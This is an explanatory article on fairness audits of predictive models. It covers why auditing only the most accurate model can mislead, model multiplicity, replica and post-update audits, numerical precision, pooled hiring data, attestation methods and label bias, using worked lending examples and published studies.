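# Choosing which model to audit for fairness: why the most accurate one can mislead

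## What a fairness audit measures and how the audited model is usually picked

A fairness audit measures how a predictive model's decisions, or its mistakes, differ between groups of people. It helps people judge whether anyone should use the model. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay, employers to predict who will do well in a job, and hospitals to predict who will fall ill. The groups are mostly those that discrimination law protects, such as racial groups, or men and women. An auditor runs the model on the records of people from each group, counts its decisions or mistakes, and compares the counts between groups.

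For most such tasks, a developer could train many models that predict about equally well. The audit normally covers only the one with the highest accuracy score. Whether that is a sensible model to audit depends on where the audit's figures come from.

### From a score to a decision

Most audited models are binary classifiers, which put each person into one of two classes, "positive" or "negative". The classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores an email at 0.51. The email goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5 and reaches the inbox if it is 0.95. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the obvious value of 0.5 is a bad choice when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

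Take a lender, and let "positive" mean that the borrower repays. Approving someone who repays is a true positive, and approving someone who defaults is a false positive. Refusing someone who would have defaulted is a true negative, and refusing someone who would have repaid is a false negative. (The labels flip if the developer builds the model to predict default instead, which is a common source of confusion.)

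Suppose the lender tests a classifier, Model 1, on 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and knows which of them repaid. The numbers here are invented. Model 1 gives each borrower a score of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.3, and the lender would approve everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, with scores of 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 16 / 10 / 14 |
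| Defaulted, with scores of 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 4 / 6 / 30 | 2 / 4 / 54 |
| True positives (TP), false negatives (FN) | 50, 10 | 26, 14 |
| False positives (FP), true negatives (TN) | 10, 30 | 6, 54 |
| Accuracy = (TP + TN) / everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate = (TP + FP) / everyone | 60% | 32% |
| True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN) | 50/60 = 83% | 26/40 = 65% |
| False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) | 10/40 = 25% | 6/60 = 10% |
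| AUC | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, rightly or wrongly. The true positive rate is the share of people the lender would approve among those who repaid, and the false positive rate is the same share among those who defaulted.

AUC ("area under the curve"), by contrast, does not depend on the threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1.0 is perfect. In group A, pairing each person who repaid with each person who defaulted gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The person who repaid has the higher score in 1,740 of them, and the two tie in 520. Counting each tie as half gives 2,000 out of 2,400, or an AUC of 0.83.

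A disparity is the difference between two groups in one of these quantities. Model 1 has no disparity in accuracy, but the lender would turn away 35% of the people in group B who would have repaid, against 17% in group A, so the disparity in the true positive rate is 18 percentage points. The disparity in selection rates is 28 points. The selection gap partly reflects that more people in group A repaid (60 against 40), and whether this excuses the gap is a moral and legal question. An auditor can compute selection rates without knowing who repaid, but needs recorded outcomes to compute true and false positive rates.

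All these figures except AUC depend on the threshold. If the lender raises it to 0.7, the selection rates fall to 44% and 18%, and the disparity in the true positive rate grows from 18 points to 27. Audits therefore work mostly with decisions. Employment audits, for instance, report selection rates and impact ratios, as *Same Model, Different People* (2026) notes. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, which at the original threshold is 32/60, or 0.53. The same paper notes that decisions can vary even when the model's weights, inputs and threshold stay the same, because a language model's outputs can change with the numerical precision and hardware used to run it. Its experiments do not show that ordinary changes of precision routinely reverse an audit's conclusion.

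### How one model comes out on top

A developer first sets aside part of the data to test how well each candidate model does on people who were not in the training data. The developer then trains the candidates on the rest, trying several types of model, several sets of input features, and a range of settings for each type. The same procedure also yields a new model with each new random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it goes through the data. The developer ranks the candidates by their score on the held-out data, keeps the top one and drops the rest.

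*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts the choices developers make when building a model into three kinds. A developer makes an intentional choice knowing how it will affect the model, such as adding a term to the training objective to reduce bias. A conventional choice follows habit, such as using a neural network where a simpler model would do. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, has effects that the developer can't predict and can learn only by training the model and examining it.

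People often rank models by accuracy in the strict sense above, which Google describes as the usual default, or by AUC. In both cases, they tend to call the top-ranked model "the most accurate model."

Researchers usually audit for fairness after they have ranked the models by performance. A typical case is a March 2026 health study by Chen, Lee and colleagues, *Social determinants of healthy aging*, which used survey answers from about 100,000 Americans aged 50 and over to predict who would reach 75 free of serious illness, cognitive impairment and assisted living. They tuned three types of model with 100 rounds of search and tested them on a held-out fifth of the data. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.786, a neural network 0.794, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, 0.795. XGBoost led the neural network by only 0.001 on AUC, but it did clearly better on the F1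 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The article's main text then gives fairness figures for XGBoost alone.

The model's true positive rate was 0.34 for Black participants and 0.81 for White participants. The ratio between the two is 0.42, far outside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that the researchers had set as acceptable. But accuracy was higher for Black participants (0.77 against 0.70), and the share of positive predictions that proved right was fairly close (0.58 against 0.67). Based on those two comparisons, the article reports "no evidence of model biases". The accuracy figure is weak support for that conclusion, because about 75% of the Black participants in the cohort did not count as ageing healthily, so predicting "no" for all of them would have been right about 75% of the time.

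The main text does not show whether the neural network or the logistic regression would have had the same gap. They might well have, since a gap that wide may come more from the data than from the choice of algorithm. But this is a guess, and figures for the two losing models would have largely settled the question.

Other health studies follow the same order. Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness of machine learning models*, predicted underweight and obesity among older adults in India. Three of their models tied for predicting underweight, with an AUC of 0.80, and they chose one of these, LightGBM, as the primary model for later analysis, including tests of methods for reducing bias. *Metabolic dynamic score and machine learning*, a study of rectal cancer treatment, compared ten techniques and checked only the best performer for gender bias. Its AUC was 0.92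 for men and 0.91 for women, which suggests that it ranks patients about equally well in both groups but doesn't show how it performs for each group at a particular threshold.

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, describe the standard approach as finding a single model that performs well and using it without asking whether other good models exist. They surveyed members of the public, who strongly opposed this approach once it was explained to them. Respondents mostly wanted a human expert to decide the cases on which good models disagree.

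### Near-best models and the trade-off between accuracy and fairness

Suppose the lender's developer had also trained a Model 2. In group A, it approves 48 of the people who repaid and 8 of those who defaulted. In group B, it approves 30 who repaid and 10 who defaulted. It makes 20 mistakes in each group, the same as Model 1, so its accuracy is also 80% in both. But its true positive rates are 80% and 75%, a disparity of 5 percentage points, compared with 18 for Model 1. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts mistakes regardless of whom they affect or what kind they are. If Model 1 had classified one more of the 200 borrowers correctly, it would have ranked first on accuracy and Model 2 would have been discarded.

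Near-best models are those whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance (ε) of the best model's. If the best accuracy is 80% and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model with an accuracy of 79% or above is near-best. The literature calls these models the Rashomon set, or the set of good models.

Model multiplicity occurs when many models have about the same accuracy but differ in other properties. Ganesh and colleagues define two models as showing multiplicity if they differ by no more than ε on each measure of performance but by more than a second threshold on another property of interest. When that property is a disparity, they call it fairness multiplicity. Fairness multiplicity has received less attention than disagreement over individual predictions, which is the subject of 35% of the papers in their review.

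A model is on the trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, if no other available model is at least as accurate and at least as fair, and better on one of the two. If the lender's candidates also include a Model 3 with 79% accuracy and a disparity of 10 points, and a Model 4 with 77% and 2 points, then Models 2 and 4 form the frontier. Choosing Model 4 over Model 2 means giving up some accuracy for more fairness. No candidate is more accurate than Model 1, but it is not on the frontier because Model 2 is equally accurate and fairer.

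A less discriminatory alternative is another model or practice that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity. The term comes from US discrimination law, under which a lender may be liable for not using one. Model 2 is clearly such an alternative to Model 1. Model 4 is one only if the lender can still meet its business need with three points less accuracy.

### From Breiman's Rashomon to model multiplicity

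Statisticians knew that many different models can be nearly as accurate as the best one long before anyone audited such models for fairness. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is a regression that may use any five of 30 variables, which gives about 140,000 possible equations. Many of these generally have an error within 1% of the smallest, but they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

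Breiman worried that if dozens of equations fit the data equally well, an analyst should not rely on any one of them to explain how nature works. Later work made the idea more exact and found that it applies widely. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, report that many real datasets have many near-best models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes this to noise, meaning outcomes that the available information does not fully determine. We should therefore expect many near-best models for predicting whether a person will reoffend or fall ill, and perhaps fewer for detecting whether a photograph contains a chair. For some types of model, including decision trees, researchers can now list or represent the whole set of near-best models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) isolates how much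 starting weights, data order and dropout (the random switching-off of parts of a network during training) contribute to the effect.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, applied the idea to fairness. In their account, a different choice at any step in building a model might have led to a model of similar accuracy. The resulting models can differ for individuals, so that one approves an applicant whom another refuses, and in aggregate, for example in the selection rates of whole groups. Many individual differences cancel out and leave the group figures unchanged, but some do not.

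Black and colleagues argue that the search for accuracy can produce more disagreement between good models, because developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which are more sensitive to arbitrary choices in training. They accept that there is only one best possible predictor, and that a model whose error approaches the lowest possible error must also approach that predictor, but they argue that real models are nowhere near it.

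Multiplicity is partly good news for developers. The "fixed model assumption", as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls it, is false, and a fairer model may be available with little or no loss of accuracy. But Black and colleagues warn that unless fairness is an explicit part of the selection, the chosen model can be "an arbitrarily bad pick" on fairness among equally accurate models, though the choice could also turn out well by chance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examines how much unfairness a deliberate choice among good models can remove, which varies by task.

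If an auditor examines only the top-ranked model, the result depends on that accident. The audit of Model 1 would show that creditworthy people in group B are 18 percentage points less likely to get a loan than those in group A. That is correct for Model 1, but readers usually go further and conclude that credit scoring is unfair to group B, that the lender's data are biased, or that the developer was careless. Those are claims about something other than Model 1. If Model 2 had ranked first, the audit would have shown a gap of 5 points with the same data and the same developer, and the same readers might have concluded that there was no problem.

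## Which model answers the question the audit is asked

"Is this model fair?" can mean at least three things, and an auditor needs different models to answer each of them.

A regulator who hears complaints from group B wants to know how the lender is treating applicants now. To find out, the auditor needs the deployed model, meaning the particular trained model, threshold and software that produce the lender's real decisions. If the lender uses Model 1, the answer is Model 1's gap of 18 percentage points in the true positive rate. Model 2 has a smaller gap, but that doesn't help applicants if the lender has never used it.

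A court may instead want to know whether the lender could have avoided the gap. To answer that, the auditor needs to compare Model 1 with the other models the lender could have used. Model 2 has the same accuracy and a gap of 5 points, so most of Model 1's gap was avoidable. Model 1's figures alone can't show this, because 18 points might have been the smallest gap possible at that accuracy with the lender's data.

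A researcher may want to know whether neural networks trained on credit records tend to disadvantage group B in general, not just at this lender. Because one trained network is only a single example, the researcher has to train many, with new random seeds and preferably new samples of borrowers, and report how much the gap varies among them.

Auditing the most accurate model in a test answers the regulator's question only if the lender went on to deploy that model. Auditing that model alone doesn't answer the court's question or the researcher's.

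### The case for auditing only the deployed model

There is a good argument for auditing only the model in use, because only its decisions have affected who gets loans, jobs and hospital care. US employment law also starts from actual decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, note that evidence of adverse impact can be enough to begin an investigation. Nobody has to show first that the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

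Other models can also make the one in use look fairer than it is. Suppose the lender trains nine more models with an average gap of 6 points and reports the average over all ten, which is about 7 points. Every refusal still came from the model with a gap of 18. The lender could also make Model 1 look good by comparing it with badly built models whose gaps exceed 20 points. The lender usually decides which models to build, so it can choose ones that make the model in use look better.

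An auditor should therefore always report the deployed model's disparity separately, never replacing it with an average. But this argument doesn't help the court, because if nobody looks at Model 2, the lender can blame its data for the whole gap. The argument also doesn't justify the common practice of auditing whichever model scored highest in a test, unless that model is the deployed one.

Even auditors who want to examine only the deployed model often end up with figures for something else.

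### Replicas built by outsiders

Some auditors can't get access to the deployed model. Colleges, for example, often buy "early warning systems", which predict which students won't finish their programmes. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, report that vendors' contracts generally forbid colleges to inspect or modify the model. At the Ontario college they studied, data scientists built the models on a platform that chooses algorithms automatically, and even they could see little of what the platform was doing.

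One way round this is to build a copy, as McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) did in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* for the early warning system at Centennial College in Ontario. The college gave them the system's design documents and 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019. They followed the documents to train one XGBoost model for domestic students and another for international students, using what the college knew about each student at intake. They then examined the predictions for 15,461 students kept out of the training data.

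In these error rates, a false positive is a student whom the model expected to finish but who didn't. Among domestic students who did not finish, the replica wrongly expected 32% of the women and 23% of the men to finish. The differences by age were much larger, with false positive rates of 61% for domestic students aged 36 to 40 and 20% for those aged 19 and 20. Among domestic students who finished, the replica wrongly expected 17% of the men and 10% of the women to fail.

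The college ranks students by their predicted chance of success, rather than acting on these yes-or-no predictions, and labels the bottom 23% High Risk, the next 27% Medium Risk and the top half Low Risk. Of the students who did not finish, 74% of the men and 63% of the women were labelled High Risk. According to McConvey and colleagues, the tiers widened the gap between men and women in that category from 36% to 40%. This change is small compared with the gaps already in the predictions, but an auditor who tested the model at an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would have missed it. Fixed percentages also mean that the cut-off score moves with each year's intake, so a student with the same score might be High Risk one year and Medium Risk the next.

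The college's production model may not treat groups exactly as the replica does. The researchers describe the replica's fidelity as "high but not perfect", but don't report how often the two models agree about a student. Two models with the same data, design and accuracy can still treat groups differently, as Models 1 and 2 do, so following the college's design produces a similar model but not an identical one. The production model very probably has a large age gap too, since the replica's miss rate is three times as high for the older students as for the younger ones. The gap of 9 points between men and women is less certain and could be noticeably larger or smaller in the production model. If the college released that model's scores for even a few hundred students, an auditor could check directly whether the findings apply to it.

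### Changes after the audit

An audit of the real model can go out of date. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, point out that a comprehensive audit can take several months, and the owner may want to retrain the model in the meantime. The US lending platform Upstart changed its model before outside reviewers had finished reviewing it. Even without retraining, raising the threshold was enough to widen Model 1's gap from 18 points to 27.

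Repeating the audit after every update would be expensive and forbidding updates is unrealistic, so Ajarra and Basu ask which updates leave the audit's figure valid. In their set-up, the auditor has a sample of people and the old model's decisions about them. The owner tells the auditor what kind of model it wants to switch to, such as a random forest. The auditor then searches for models of that kind whose gap in selection rates is within a set tolerance of the old model's. If the owner chooses a model from this set, which Ajarra and Basu call the "prospect class", the old figure still holds.

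Model 1 approves 60% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 28 points. With a tolerance of one point, a new model that approves 55% and 27% would belong to the prospect class. Model 2 approves 56% and 40%, a gap of 16 points, so it would not belong, although it is fairer. Membership means that the gap has stayed about the same, whether it was good or bad. Other measures, such as the true positive rate, can still change. And because the definition ignores the direction of the gap, a model that approves 32% of group A and 60% of group B would belong too.

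The theory's main result concerns how many records the auditor needs, which depends on how flexible the new kind of model is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom models of that kind can divide into approved and refused in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu argue that an auditor only needs to distinguish divisions that produce different gaps in selection rates between groups. For example, there are eight ways to approve or refuse two people from group A and one from group B, but they produce only five different gaps (100 or 50 points in favour of either group, or zero). Ajarra and Basu's "SP dimension", named after statistical parity (equal selection rates), counts only divisions with different gaps, so it is never larger than the VC dimension. The number of records needed to find one suitable model grows in proportion to the SP dimension,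 and roughly quadruples each time the auditor wants to halve the error.

They also prove that the task is impossible for kinds of model with an infinite VC dimension. This result doesn't apply to real models, because they have a limited number of parameters, but the task could still require an enormous number of records for a big neural network.

Ajarra and Basu ran experiments on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, and on a dataset of student performance, replacing a logistic regression with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled records, their estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the student data. They also write that the error stayed below their tolerance of half a point, which does not fit these figures. An error of 2.3 points hardly matters when the gap is 28 points, but it could decide whether a model passes a 5-point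 limit.

There are two bigger obstacles in practice. The owner has to tell the auditor in advance what kind of model is coming. The theory also compares the old and new models on the same population, but owners often retrain because the population has changed.

### Different hardware or arithmetic

Even when the owner changes neither the trained model nor the threshold, a decision can flip because computers round numbers differently depending on the chip, the software and the numerical format. This happens only when the rounding error is at least as large as the distance between the person's score and the threshold, so it affects only people whose scores were close to the threshold.

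Zhang and Chu measured the effect in *Same Model, Different People*. They scored records from four public datasets, on income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission, using fixed models under different arithmetic. In one set of runs, they kept the stored weights identical and changed only how the chip multiplied and added. Switching to TF32, a faster but less exact number format, changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another. The people affected were not all the same on the two chips. No audit verdict changed in the main analysis, but when the researchers weighted the records to represent the surveyed population, one gap rose from 4.999 to just over 5 points, crossing their limit of 5.

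They also tested the cruder shortcuts that companies use to run models cheaply, and these had larger effects. Storing and processing the numbers in an 8-bit format (FP8) changed 3,654 of the 204,204 decisions. When a larger language model was used to predict who had a job, it failed an audit by sex at full precision, with a gap in selection rates of 5.7 points, but passed under FP8, with a gap of 4.2 points.

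However, the change to FP8 had mostly worked like a lower threshold. It had raised scores, so the model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, but it had not made the model fairer. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the FP8 gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again.

Changing the hardware or format did not alter any verdict under the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact. Retraining a small neural network with a new random seed changed 6 of its 60 verdicts. An auditor with limited time should therefore ask about retraining and thresholds before asking about hardware. But Zhang and Chu warn that an owner could try configurations until one passes, so they want the auditor to specify the permitted configurations before seeing any results.

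### One hiring tool, many decisions

An auditor with the right model, threshold and software can still go wrong by pooling decisions that should be analyzed separately. This is a particular risk with hiring tools, because one vendor may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from the vendor pymetrics on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and those who score lower are unlikely to get any further.

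Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, well above 0.8. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers, which pooled the applications in the same way, also found no problem.

But people apply to individual positions, not to pymetrics as a whole. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

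Pooling positions can hide this because disparities in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. The tool recommends 60 White and 40 Black applicants for one job, an impact ratio of 0.67, and 50 White and 65 Black applicants for the other. Across both jobs, it recommends 110 White and 105 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.95. Bommasani and colleagues found that combining only positions in the same broad occupation also hid nearly all of the adverse impact, except in architecture and engineering.

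Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some with low ratios by chance. To guard against this, the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, counted a ratio below 0.8 only if it was statistically significant, and corrected for the number of tests. Without that last correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. Missing data are a more serious weakness. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers think they undercounted the positions with adverse impact as a result.

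They recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, may currently encourage pooling data instead. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of it.

Some employers sort applicants into three or five bands instead of using a single cut-off at 0.5, and an employer that interviews only the top band may have quite different selection rates. The researchers have strong evidence about what happened to applicants, but they did not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't say whether pymetrics or the employers had a less discriminatory alternative.

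### Tying the audit to the deployed model

The simplest safeguard is a precise record of what the auditor tested. It should cover the model's weights, how inputs are processed, the software and hardware settings, and the exact rule that turns scores into decisions. For a system like Centennial's, the rule includes both the percentages and the cut-off scores they produced. The auditor can also publish a "hash" of the model file, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A hash of the weights alone is not enough, because an owner can change the cut-off scores without changing the weights.

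The auditor can then run the audit's records through the live system and compare the decisions. *Same Model, Different People* recommends reopening an audit after any change of chip, driver or software settings, and keeping its result only if rescoring the records gives the same decisions and verdicts. For ordinary models trained on tables of data, scoring took minutes. Zhang and Chu note that New York's bias audits, US guidance for banks and US rules on changes to medical devices do not cover numerical precision.

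Someone also has to decide in advance which changes call for a new audit. The EU's AI Act has such a trigger, though for a general compliance check rather than a fairness audit. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk AI system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives the examples of a change of operating system or software architecture, if it may affect compliance. When a system keeps learning in use, the resulting changes don't count if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start. For fairness, a sensible extra trigger would be a marked change in who applies, because this can alter the disparity even if the system stays the same.

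All of this relies on an honest owner. A dishonest one could show the auditor a fair model and use another for customers. *Attestable Audits* (2025) tries to prevent this with a design in which the audit runs inside a sealed part of a processor, which issues a signed statement containing hashes of the model's weights and code. Users can later check that their answers come from the same model, and the owner doesn't have to reveal the weights to anyone.

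Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use cryptography instead. Their method relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It has three stages:

- The owner commits to a model, in a way that makes any later change detectable, and proves that its disparity on a test dataset is below an agreed limit.
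- Each customer who gets a decision sends the auditor a scrambled fingerprint of the question and the answer. The auditor can't read it, but the owner can't alter the record afterwards.
- The auditor checks the disparity over all the recorded decisions, picks a random sample from each group, and makes the owner prove that the committed model produced those answers.

The sample can be fairly small. If the owner's cheating changes the measured disparity by ε and the auditor checks ν decisions from each group, the chance of catching the owner is at least 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν. With 3,800 decisions from each group, an owner who hides one percentage point of disparity has at most about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping. In tests on a laptop with a simple model, each customer waited about a quarter of a second and the audit took under an hour and a half. The last stage also addresses a weakness of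 one-off certificates, which is that a model that is fair on a fixed dataset may not be fair to the people who turn up later. The published version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), emphasises this weakness.

The guarantee depends on the owner, the auditor and the customers not colluding, and on customers giving true information about themselves. The system also requires data on which group each customer belongs to, which pymetrics lacked for most of its applicants.

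## What "most accurate" means and how picking by it distorts the finding

Accuracy gives every decision in the test data the same weight, so large groups affect the score more than small ones, and a wrongly refused loan counts the same as a wrongly approved one. Accuracy also treats a decision as correct if it matches the recorded outcome, which may be wrong or missing. Any of these weaknesses can make a model with an unusually large or small disparity rank first and be chosen for the audit.

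### Large groups outweigh small ones

Suppose group M makes up 90% of the people and group N 10%. Then

overall accuracy = 0.9 × accuracy in M + 0.1 × accuracy in N

A gain of one point in group M therefore makes up for a loss of nine points in group N. The three models below are invented and are called X, Y and Z to distinguish them from the lender's Models 1 to 4.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
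|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in group M | 92% | 91% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy in group N | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.8% | 89.7% | 89.85% |
| Gap between the groups | 22 points | 13 points | 6.5 points |

If the developer has trained only X and Y, X is more accurate by a tenth of a point, so the auditor picks it and reports a gap of 22 points. Y is almost as accurate with a gap of 13 points, so at least 9 of the 22 points can be avoided with almost no loss of accuracy. Readers who see only the result for X may conclude that group N is simply harder to predict and that any accurate model would have a gap this large.

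If the developer has also trained Z, the auditor picks Z as the most accurate model and reports a gap of 6.5 points. That figure is correct for Z, but Z's gap may be small by chance. If the same training usually produces models like X and Y, the gap is normally two or three times as large, and the audit misses this. The larger gap will probably return when the developer retrains.

The ranking is also mostly luck. On a test set of 10,000 people, Model X gets about 8,980 right, Y about 8,970 and Z about 8,985. The standard error, which is how much a score typically varies from one random test set to another, is √(0.898 × 0.102 / 10,000) for Model X, or 0.3 percentage points. That is two to six times the differences between the models.

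However, the standard error of each score exaggerates the doubt about which model is better. All three models are tested on the same people, so if the test set happens to include many hard cases, all their scores fall. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by counting only the people whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the developer had tested X and Y on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.43 points. If, on the same sample, X alone is correct for 205 people and Y alone is correct for 195, X leads by 10 people, with a standard error of about √(205 + 195) = 20 people, or 0.2 points. This is less than half the standard error for separate samples, but still twice X's lead.

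The gaps are much easier to tell apart than the accuracies. With 1,000 people from group N in the test set, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points for X and 1.2 for Z, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference between gaps of 22 and 6.5 points. Z clearly works better for group N, even though the test data are too limited to establish which model is the most accurate.

In *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017) compared two ways of predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. One used the score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, and the other used only the number of prior offences. COMPAS was 66% accurate and the count was 64% accurate, but they disagreed about 32% of the 6,150 defendants. Among young men who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk much more often than White defendants,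 while the count had almost no such gap. Chouldechova and G'Sell also prove that the difference between two models' disparities depends only on the people they classify differently, so paired comparison works for disparities as well as for accuracy.

### Errors with different costs

Different kinds of error can hurt different people. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that in lending, a bad loan mostly hurts the lender and a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

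The lender's Models 1 and 2 from earlier each make 40 mistakes. Model 1 approves 16 people who default and refuses 24 who would have repaid. Model 2 approves 18 who default and refuses 22 who would have repaid. If a default costs the lender five times as much as a missed good loan, Model 1's mistakes cost 16 × 5 + 24 = 104 units and Model 2's cost 112. Model 2 has the smaller disparity but would cost the lender slightly more, which can't be seen from their equal accuracy. An auditor who wants to know whether a fairer model would serve the business as well should ask what each type of mistake costs, even though the less fair model may turn out to be cheaper.

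A survey by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, shows how much people care about overall accuracy. They described three imaginary algorithms for predicting skin cancer:

- One was right for 94% of patients (99% of men and 89% of women).
- One was right for 91% (92% of men and 90% of women).
- One was right for 86% of both men and women.

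*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a question about which model was "fairest", and reports that people overwhelmingly chose the 94% model despite its 10-point gap between the sexes. But participants were originally asked which algorithm was morally more desirable for use in hospitals. Someone could think the 94% model less fair and still want hospitals to use it. Srivastava and colleagues found that people put more weight on accuracy when more was at stake, for example with skin cancer rather than flu, or jail time rather than bail.

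Choosing the 94% model over the 86% one is easy to defend, because the 86% model is equally accurate for women and men but less accurate for both than the 94% model. The choice between the 94% and 91% models is harder, because the 91% model is one point more accurate for women but seven points less accurate for men.

Forde and colleagues, who also measured how disparities vary among 50 chest X-ray models, argue that the choice might change if the disease were breast cancer. Men get it much less often than women, but overall accuracy would still give men's results about half the weight. One percentage point is 100 out of 10,000 women. If the 94% model misses cancer in those 100 women, the 91% model may well be the better choice, but the case for switching is much weaker if the errors are only false alarms. The accuracy figures don't distinguish missed cancers from false alarms.

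In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues showed people pairs of equally accurate algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory. Each scenario had 100 participants. When the task was predicting crime, 80% gave answers that closely fitted a definition of discrimination as unequal selection rates, and 73% did when it was predicting skin cancer. This suggests that people care about group differences when neither model is more accurate. However, the participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and 74% of them were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticises the study for assuming that ordinary people's judgements can serve as a standard of what is fair.

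### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Developers check predictions against labels, the outcomes in the records. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) define label bias as a systematic error in how the records measure the outcome of interest. Police data, for example, record arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

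The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme.

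The algorithm looked fair when judged by costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer access to care, lower trust and doctors' biases as likely reasons. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

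The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on who got help. They swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the group selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% comes from swapping patients, but *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes this increase as what would have happened if a closer measure of need had replaced cost. The researchers also trained new models on different labels, which produced smaller but still large changes. For the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, the table shows their share of all costs and of all chronic conditions, and the share of them who were Black.

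| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

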